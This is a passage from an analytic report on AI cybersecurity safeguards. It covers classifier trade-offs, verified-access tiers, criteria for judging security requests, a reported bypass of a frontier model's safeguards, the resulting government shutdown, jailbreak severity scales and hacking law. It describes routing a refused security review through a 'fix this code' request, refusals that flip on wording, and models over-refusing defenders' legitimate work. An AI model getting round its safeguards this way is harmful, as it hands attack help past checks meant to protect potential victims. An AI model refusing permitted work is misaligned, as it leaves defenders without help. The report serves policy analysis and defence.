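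Suppose the developer narrows the margin, so that the classifier blocks only 1% of harmless requests but also catches only 95% of harmful ones. It stops 9,990 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones. Almost 40,000 more harmless requests get an answer, but so do 40 more harmful ones. The narrower margin is clearly better if those 40 requests ask for things that any search engine would supply, but probably not if one of them would produce an attack that shuts down a hospital.

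The wrong blocks behind the 5% average also fall unevenly, because few people who want a poem or a recipe will ever set off a cybersecurity classifier. If 100,000 of the million requests concern security and all the wrong blocks fall among them, the classifier stops about half of the harmless security requests. A security team would find the model close to unusable, even though most users would hardly notice the filter.

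A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests may stop fewer than 99% of attackers, because someone who is blocked can reword the request and try again, or split a task into pieces that each look innocent. This is one reason developers also monitor how accounts behave over time.

### Anthropic's verified tiers

People with a legitimate need can have some of these blocks lifted through verification. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its programme from a single level of access into three.

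| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, assessing and validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, offensive tools, exploit development | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
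| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Applicants for the first tier prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Applicants for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of competence. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, and an in-house team can submit a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

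In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This makes the owner's permission, which a classifier cannot check, part of the decision again. But Anthropic gets this assurance once, from the applicant, rather than from the owners of the systems the team later tests. By default, Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

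The tiers cover an organisation's work on its own systems and its independent bug-bounty research. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval for each service it sells. In the usual arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

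Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access, which lets them use Claude to help validate a vulnerability. Only organisations can get its help with exploit development. In practice the two jobs overlap, since the usual way to validate a vulnerability is to write a proof of concept. The programme doesn't specify how close that proof of concept may come to a working exploit.

### OpenAI's cyber models

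OpenAI began its own scheme in February 2026, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of its model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift in effort from restricting what OpenAI's models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

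The scheme now has two levels, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them OpenAI models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for tasks that include validating exploits.

OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test of how often a model completes advanced requests, including requests for exploit chains and ways to bypass login checks.

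| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training led it to refuse nearly all of them anyway. Only a differently trained model changed the result. Daybreak Blue can still be useful for the work OpenAI recommends it for, such as code review and incident response, which this test leaves out. The figures also don't show whether any refusal was a mistake, since OpenAI wants its ordinary model to refuse unverified users who ask for a chain of exploits.

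A model can refuse less without being more skilled. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. But on a harder test of exploit development, Sol did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. So for some tasks the general model already has the skill, and its refusals and filters keep the public from using it.

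The newest model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5, 2026. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI is at first offering it only to a small number of approved customers, for fear that malicious users could greatly strengthen their cyberattacks with it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses a risk that an identity check can't, since a permissive model working for an honest tester might still attack a system the tester never meant to include.

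An identity check also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account, so both companies set security conditions for access. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods from December 15, even for its lowest tier.

### Judging the content of a request

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, think that developers often sort requests by the wrong features. A ban on a whole topic blocks defenders along with attackers. Relying on the user's stated purpose is no better, because attackers can lie about it. The paper proposes judging the technical content of a request on five criteria:

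- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the model would carry out if it complied.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that the attack could do, taking into account how far it could spread and how easily the victim could reverse it.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer, from something a novice could do to the work of someone with ten years' experience.
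- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often defenders make such requests in their normal work.

The first three criteria are used to estimate what an attacker would gain. Contribution and complexity indicate how much more likely the attack is to succeed with the model's help, and offensive risk indicates how bad a successful attack would be. The last two criteria are used to estimate what defenders would lose from a refusal. Complexity also affects that estimate, since an expert answer can help most when a defender lacks the expertise.

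The first criterion resembles the range from description to working exploit. In the paper's examples, checking code for ordinary programming errors contributes nothing to an attack, and searching it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets and attacks them, it contributes nearly everything. The level of detail is one of five criteria, and a large defensive benefit can outweigh it.

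Security experts developed the criteria by writing benign, dual-use and malicious requests and labelling them while ignoring any stated intent. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the criteria until they found no more obvious cases.

The extra criteria can separate requests that established systems for classifying attacks group together. For example, three such systems put a request for help making a program start automatically on a Windows computer in the same class as a request to do this on a particular kind of network device. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as lower in risk, simpler and much more common among legitimate users, so a policy could reasonably allow it and refuse the other.

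The paper also reports an informal test of three unnamed frontier models. All three refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and opened with different words. They also refused a request to harvest data from websites but complied with one to copy files that probably contained passwords and then clear the access logs, even though the second request looks considerably more like a crime. These results show that the models' refusals depended partly on wording, but a handful of prompts can't show how often such reversals happen.

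The case for ignoring stated intent is stronger for claims of good intent than for admissions of malice. Anyone can claim to be a defender, so the claim should count for little, but an honest user has no reason to profess malice. Anthropic refuses any request with stated malicious intent at every level of verified access, and a developer could keep that rule while judging all other requests by their content.

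The framework's creators give three example policies for deciding which requests to allow, but don't recommend a particular one. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and the creators expect it to block many useful requests. The other two use all five criteria. A request for an exploit, for example, might make a meaningful contribution to a medium-risk attack and need a practitioner's skill. Both of the looser policies allow such a request if its defensive benefit is significant and defenders often make similar requests. If the benefit is only moderate and such requests are uncommon, only the most permissive policy allows it.

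Those labels are matters of judgement. The experts disagreed about how much skill one task required, and the paper calls the frequency ratings highly subjective. It does not settle how to assign the labels automatically, which a service with millions of users would need. Its examples illustrate how a policy would handle requests, but they don't measure how many attackers and defenders it would block.

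Splitting an attack into small requests is a more serious problem, because each piece may score low on contribution. Linder and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which individually modest requests added up to a large part of an attack. They accept that a framework for single requests is not enough and developers also have to watch for patterns across requests.

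A policy can sort requests by both content and identity. The paper suggests giving verified users a more permissive policy, and perhaps treating help with code differently from carrying out an action. OpenAI's example from May already combines content and identity, since once the user is verified, the standard model will write the exploit but not run it against a live address.

### Wrongly blocked defenders

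Developers admit that their safeguards stop legitimate work. OpenAI says that the filters on its general models can block defenders, and that security researchers faced persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had built for them. Anthropic warned in June that its newest classifier would interrupt ordinary coding more often. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised Fable 5 but called its launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

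This is good evidence that over-blocking happens, particularly because some of it comes from companies with a commercial reason to play it down, but it gives little idea of how often. Measuring the rate would require a sample of real security requests and reliable information about whether each requester was authorised, and developers seldom have that information. OpenAI's completion figures don't measure the rate either, because they come from a test of especially sensitive requests rather than a representative sample of what defenders ask for.

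The developers mainly reply that they knowingly accepted this drawback and that verification spares the people it affects most. Lack of money can also keep defenders out. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to a programme that includes subsidised access for those who protect essential services.

They also promise to make the safeguards more precise. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests, which shows that a wide margin at launch need not be permanent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Neither result is specific to cybersecurity, where a request's legitimacy more often depends on who is making it, so better classifiers may help less there.

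Verification helps only people who apply and qualify. A security team that is blocked every day has good reason to apply. An administrator who wants to check one server after reading an advisory probably won't submit a passport to do it, and will be limited to the ordinary model's responses. Anthropic also tells verified users that they may still meet refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

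## How serious is a reported bypass, and who decides?

Any filter will sometimes fail, and someone then has to judge how much the failure matters. In June 2026 the AI industry had no agreed way to make that judgment. The US government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about one reported bypass of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating such findings.

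### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept most people from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

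Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share a report on getting past the safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the June 9 release several times beforehand and officials had not objected.

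The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models and gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

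The order did not bar American users, but they lost access too. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that US export controls treat giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris, along with Anthropic's own noncitizen staff. It took effect immediately, before Anthropic had a reliable way to tell these users from other users. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script messaged Fable 5 every minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

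*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. The identity checks that developers already run for security professionals might have let some citizens keep their access. They would have helped less where a business customer's staff come from several countries and share one account.

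### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code they had planted flaws in. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the patches, manually and in several steps.

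Anthropic instead says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating an exploit. Both descriptions may well refer to the same kind of code. A script that checks a patch usually has to try to exploit the flaw, so a defender can call it a test and a worried official can call it an exploit.

Neither account describes the model choosing a victim, breaking into a live system or linking several flaws into a larger attack. Mythos was notable for linking flaws on its own, and Kahn points out that the technique Moussouris describes did not unlock that ability.

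The claim that the technique gave access to Mythos was therefore an inference. Sources told Axios that Amazon had shown how to reach portions of Mythos that threatened national security. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, described a bypass of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In one sense the claim is true, because the two products share a model, and anything Fable 5's safeguards fail to stop comes from that model. But a request that gets past the filter for one kind of task won't necessarily get past it for others. Getting past it for every kind would take a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said that nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing, which had involved the US government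 and Britain's AI Security Institute.

According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor cited a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when discussing the Fable jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from inside China. Testing Fable 5 on sample code could not have shown whether the group had access to Mythos.

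### Ordinary repair work or a breached barrier?

Anthropic based its case on comparisons with other models. At first it named only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that could match the results. By the end of June, it had found that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that these outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass technique, because other models' success on easy flaws doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code.

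Moussouris argued that a model has not had its guardrails bypassed when it repairs a file, explains why the repair matters and writes tests that confirm it worked, because defenders need this help. She also thought that developers could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so, as Kahn notes, an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in somebody else's code. Her argument therefore depends on defenders gaining more from the help than attackers do.

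Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories granted that models of Mythos's class are good at finding flaws and weaponising exploits, but wrote that the models are "not uniquely good at these tasks". According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is useful evidence of how professionals already worked with AI, but we can learn little from it about what Amazon found.

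On the government's side, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. He said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the bypass. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

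If a simple request defeats a filter within days of launch, an official has some reason to doubt the rest of the filter and not to wait for proof, since an attack might come first. Outsiders had also used information from a data breach to reach the restricted version of Mythos in April. Anthropic replied that the request had only entered the safety margin. An official without their own test results would have had to take the company's word for where that margin ended.

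Anthropic had assumed that some jailbreaks would succeed, and aimed to keep them narrow or very difficult to produce while it watched for misuse. It therefore expected narrow bypasses, whereas the administration saw this one as a failure of the protection that had justified selling the model.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic "refused" to fix the bypass. An official told Axios that efforts to get the company to pull the model on Friday morning had failed. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As of June 15, it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. The date matters because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier if it had known for only a day, but would have had less of an excuse if it had known since launch.

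### Who had read the report

| Party | Access to the report | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers wrote it | Has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing |
| Administration officials | Amazon shared it with them, according to Axios | Responsible for national security; the Pentagon was separately in court with Anthropic |
| David Sacks | Cited conversations with people inside and outside government | Adviser to the president |
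| Anthropic | Reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order | Had two new models off the market |
| Katie Moussouris | Read it at Anthropic's request | Runs a vulnerability-management firm; sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee |
| Signatories of the open letter | Had not read it, according to Moussouris | Many work in security, where they rely on such models |

Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its concern more believable. But that concern doesn't make the finding serious, and Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

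Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She has long experience of vulnerability disclosure, but Anthropic chose her. Kahn quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that consulting her had inflamed the dispute. The administration's view of her has no bearing on whether she described the experiment correctly, but it does show that there were few, if any, referees both sides trusted.

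### How the controls came off

For a time the government's conditions looked impossible to meet. According to the news site AInauten's summary of a WIRED report, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, and the National Security Agency had reportedly found ways to disable Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the government had evidence beyond Amazon's, but how serious the bypass was depends on what the agency then got the model to do.

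Nobody could have met the Commerce Department's demand. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, which is part of that department, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

Officials also had a less technical condition in mind. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios report in which a source said that, without a jailbreak-proof model, the answer might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

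The government eventually accepted more modest measures. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported technique, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

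Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, since the new classifier nearly always blocks the technique, but right that it would hinder harmless coding work.

The episode did not settle who should decide next time. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called this a "de-facto licensing regime".

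### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the Fable 5 bypass is also helping to write the rules for rating bypasses.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes.

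| Axis | What the rater estimates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
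| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The rater scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the rater stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The reasoning is that a technique that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools creates no new danger. If the score is above zero, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

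The rater may raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that the developer cannot fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones. The draft does not make clear whether any of these could raise the level of a jailbreak that stopped at zero.

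Capability gain and ease of weaponisation both involve expertise, the first in hacking and the second in handling AI models, such as knowing how to rephrase a prompt that fails. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert hacker can tell which two are real, the capability gain score falls because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

### Why publication alone can raise a score

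On this scale, raters score ease of weaponisation as though the attacker already had the "recipe" for the jailbreak. They score discoverability separately, based on how hard the recipe is to get.

Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A researcher finds a jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease of weaponisation, and tells only the developer. Discoverability is 0, so the total is 7. If the researcher posts the full technique online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11. The model, the prompt and the possible attacks haven't changed, but the jailbreak may now belong in a higher band. If someone then packages it as a tool that anybody can run, ease of weaponisation could also rise to 4, bringing the total to 12.

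The level of detail in a write-up should therefore affect the discoverability score, though a one-line hint may be enough for a full score if the jailbreak is very simple.

This part of the scale makes sense as a measure of danger, but it could give researchers an incentive to publish. A jailbreak scores lower if the researcher keeps it private, and Anthropic plans to use the scores to calibrate its response. The same bypass might therefore be fixed more slowly because the person who reported it behaved responsibly. Schneier complained of much the same problem with private reports of software flaws. A developer could avoid this by basing its deadline for a fix on the score the technique would get if it leaked.

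### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that it let attackers run virtually any code on an affected system. An estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, and the flaw received the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It was disclosed on December 9, 2021, and the security firm Check Point counted 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days, according to ITPro's *Log4Shell*.

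If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been very large, because an attacker could have entered a great many systems that nobody was defending. If the technique could find only this one vulnerability, it would have scored 0 for breadth, lowering its total. A rater could then have raised the level at their discretion, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

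If a current model found Log4Shell after the same kind of jailbreak, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The model would have done the same thing as in the previous case, with only the tools available to everyone else having changed.

A rating therefore needs a date. A jailbreak could fall from a high level to CJS-0 within months, without any fix, if freely available models caught up. The software flaw it helps exploit can still be dangerous when the jailbreak scores zero. An attacker who finds any unpatched copy of Log4j still running can do as much damage as in 2021, without needing the jailbreak.

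A jailbreak that gets a model to find a vulnerability scores lower on this scale if the vulnerability has already been published, because the model's help adds less. The score rises if the jailbreak itself is published, because more attackers can use it.

Anthropic's example of the highest rating, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Its example of the lowest, CJS-0, is a sample attack of a kind found in common tutorials.

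### Where the Amazon finding would fall

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding is CJS-0. Weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, and they needed no bypass to find the flaws, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there.

The bypass would have looked more serious on the other axes. The technique worked on several flaws, so breadth would have been above zero. Ease of weaponisation might have fallen in the middle, since the request was simple but the researchers had to do some of the work by hand. Discoverability would probably have been high even before the news coverage, because a programmer could make such a request without meaning to bypass anything.

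This makes the judgement about capability gain unusually important. Suppose a jailbreak scored 3 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponisation and 4 for discoverability on the illustrative scale. The rater ignores those nine points if the capability gain is 0, but counts them if it is 1, for a total of 10. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the jailbreak from informational to something a developer has to treat as urgent.

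Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about capability gain. Anthropic compared the answers in the report with what other models could produce. An official could reply that the right comparison is between other models and the most that the technique could get out of Fable 5. The scale would not have settled this in June, but it would have suggested applying the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos can find, to see whether Fable 5 finds them. If it had, capability gain would have been well above zero, and the administration would have had a much stronger case.

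### Objections to a developer's scale

Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI developers to software makers rating the flaws in their own products, and expects the same doubts about credibility. The rule that discretion can only raise a score partly addresses those doubts, because a developer can't use it to lower an inconvenient total afterwards. But the developer can still score capability gain at zero to begin with. Developers are also well placed to choose which rival models to test and on which tasks.

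In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release, so researchers with fewer connections may well fare worse. With a common severity scale, a company would at least have to say which axis it disputes.

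Severity scores may also be a poor guide to which problems to fix first, as they have been in software security. CVSS gave the software industry a common language, and many organisations used its scores to set repair priorities, but the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Resilient Cyber cites research that found relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

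Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because it rates a technique without considering where the model runs. A jailbreak would get the same score whether it makes a customer-service chatbot produce harmful text or makes an agent with access to a company's live systems take harmful actions. Organisations could add this context themselves, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did so for CVSS.

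Adding the scores also hides what kind of danger a jailbreak poses. On the illustrative scale, a public trick that helps novices a little could have the same total as a secret technique that helps experts a lot. A developer might want to block the trick that afternoon but spend a month understanding the technique. The total is useful for deciding which report to read first, but a response team would still need the four separate scores.

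### Other scales and the industry proposal

Before Anthropic's draft, people coordinating jailbreak reports had to describe severity in words. CERT/CC, for example, published a note on two jailbreaks that between them affected models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It called them "of low severity on their own" but gave no score that readers could compare with other findings.

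Two other scoring systems now overlap with Anthropic's. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 used by a bounty programme for AI flaws. The score depends on how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on, and how fully and accurately the output delivers what the user asked for. It could rate a finding like Amazon's nearly the opposite way, because 0DIN's system scores a technique higher if it works on every company's model, whereas Anthropic's scale gives a low score to output that an attacker could easily get from other models.

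OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The system covers many kinds of AI flaws, including jailbreaks, poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers it the right place for a jailbreak scale, though the newsletter's author is also a founding member. The author mainly fears that each company and regulator will keep its own scale, and that security teams will have to translate between them.

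In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide scale would reduce the risk of developers using incompatible scales, but it would leave them setting the standard for judging their own models.

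*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for federal agencies to set hazard levels for AI within six months, modeled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would then check that companies had the safeguards required at each level. Because these levels would apply to models, they could be used alongside the industry's scales for individual jailbreaks. The Fable 5 case might then have been classed as a low-severity jailbreak of a high-hazard model, but officials would still have needed a rule for when that combination justifies a shutdown.

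## What do laws and regulators say about write-ups, tools and research?

Company policies bind customers, but criminal and export law can apply to anyone who studies or publishes a flaw. Very little of that law mentions jailbreaks, and most of the statutes are older than chatbots. They differ mainly in how far ahead of a break-in they apply. US computer-crime law focuses on the break-in itself, British and European law also covers people who supply the means for one, and China restricts what researchers may publish. The newest AI laws regulate developers and mostly don't cover write-ups.

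### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of govinfo's *Title 18*. Most of its offences require a person to access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. A researcher who attacks a copy of a program on their own machine does neither, and the act does not make it an offence merely to possess or describe an exploit.

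Parts of the act come close to covering publication. One provision applies to anybody who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. This includes information as well as code, but only when it is used to do damage. Posting an exploit on a website sends it to readers, but it does no damage until one of them runs it against a victim.

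Another provision bans trafficking in passwords "or similar information" that would let someone access a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that exact instructions for exploiting a flaw are similar to a password, since both can give the reader access. The argument looks weak against most write-ups, because the prosecutor would also have to prove intent to defraud.

The act's extortion offence requires an intent to extort money or something else of value, so telling a company "I will publish in 90 days" doesn't qualify on its own. A researcher who asks for payment in return for silence is at much greater legal risk. Conspiracy is also an offence, so a person who writes an exploit for a gang's planned break-in can be guilty without accessing the victim's computer.

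For most researchers, the legal risk lies in the testing, especially when they test somebody else's system. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases over good-faith security research. Under its policy, which uses the US Copyright Office's definition, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of product or its users.

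The last condition indirectly covers publication. A write-up that helps administrators patch their servers clearly promotes security. Posting a working exploit a day after finding the flaw, without warning the maker, is harder to defend as promoting security, although some advocates of full disclosure would defend it. The policy does not specify how much detail a write-up may include.

The US Department of Justice will not charge somebody with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of a website open to the public, for example by embellishing a dating profile against the site's rules. Jailbreaking a chatbot against the developer's usage policy looks similar. But if a company, such as an AI developer, sends a researcher an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the Department will treat any later access as unauthorised.

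Even without a letter, it is uncertain how the CFAA applies to a jailbreak. The policy allows a charge of exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the defendant entered a forbidden one. A user who gets a forbidden answer through their own account has not obviously entered a forbidden area. A prosecutor might reply that the classifier is the barrier, and under the policy a barrier can count as a warning even if it fails. That argument seems strained to me because the rules are about files and folders, but the policy does not rule it out.

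The policy also protects researchers only from federal prosecutors. It is internal guidance that defendants have no right to rely on in court. The CFAA separately lets victims sue, for instance when a violation costs them at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the incident. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the 2022 revision did not change this civil liability. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who run disclosure programmes, no reform of the statute had progressed in Congress by May 2026.

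### Supplying tools in Britain and Europe

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply before any attack takes place. It covers an "article" that could be used to break into a computer or impair it. Making, adapting or supplying the article is an offence if the person intends it to be used for such a crime. Supplying it is also an offence if the person believes it is likely to be used for one. Obtaining it is an offence if the person means to commit such a crime with it or pass it on for one. The maximum sentence is two years.

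The section's definition of an "article" includes "any program or data held in electronic form". A blog post is data in electronic form, so the section could in principle cover an explanation as well as an exploit. It could also cover the text of a jailbreak if its author expects people to use it to make a model write ransomware. British law therefore does not distinguish between description and code, and an author's protection depends on what they intended or believed.

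Prosecutors in England and Wales apply the section using the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance. Possession alone is not an offence, and suspecting that someone might misuse an article is not the same as believing it. To decide whether criminal use was likely, prosecutors look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts circulating it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the article was developed solely to commit an offence, whether it is sold widely through legitimate channels, and whether it has many lawful users.

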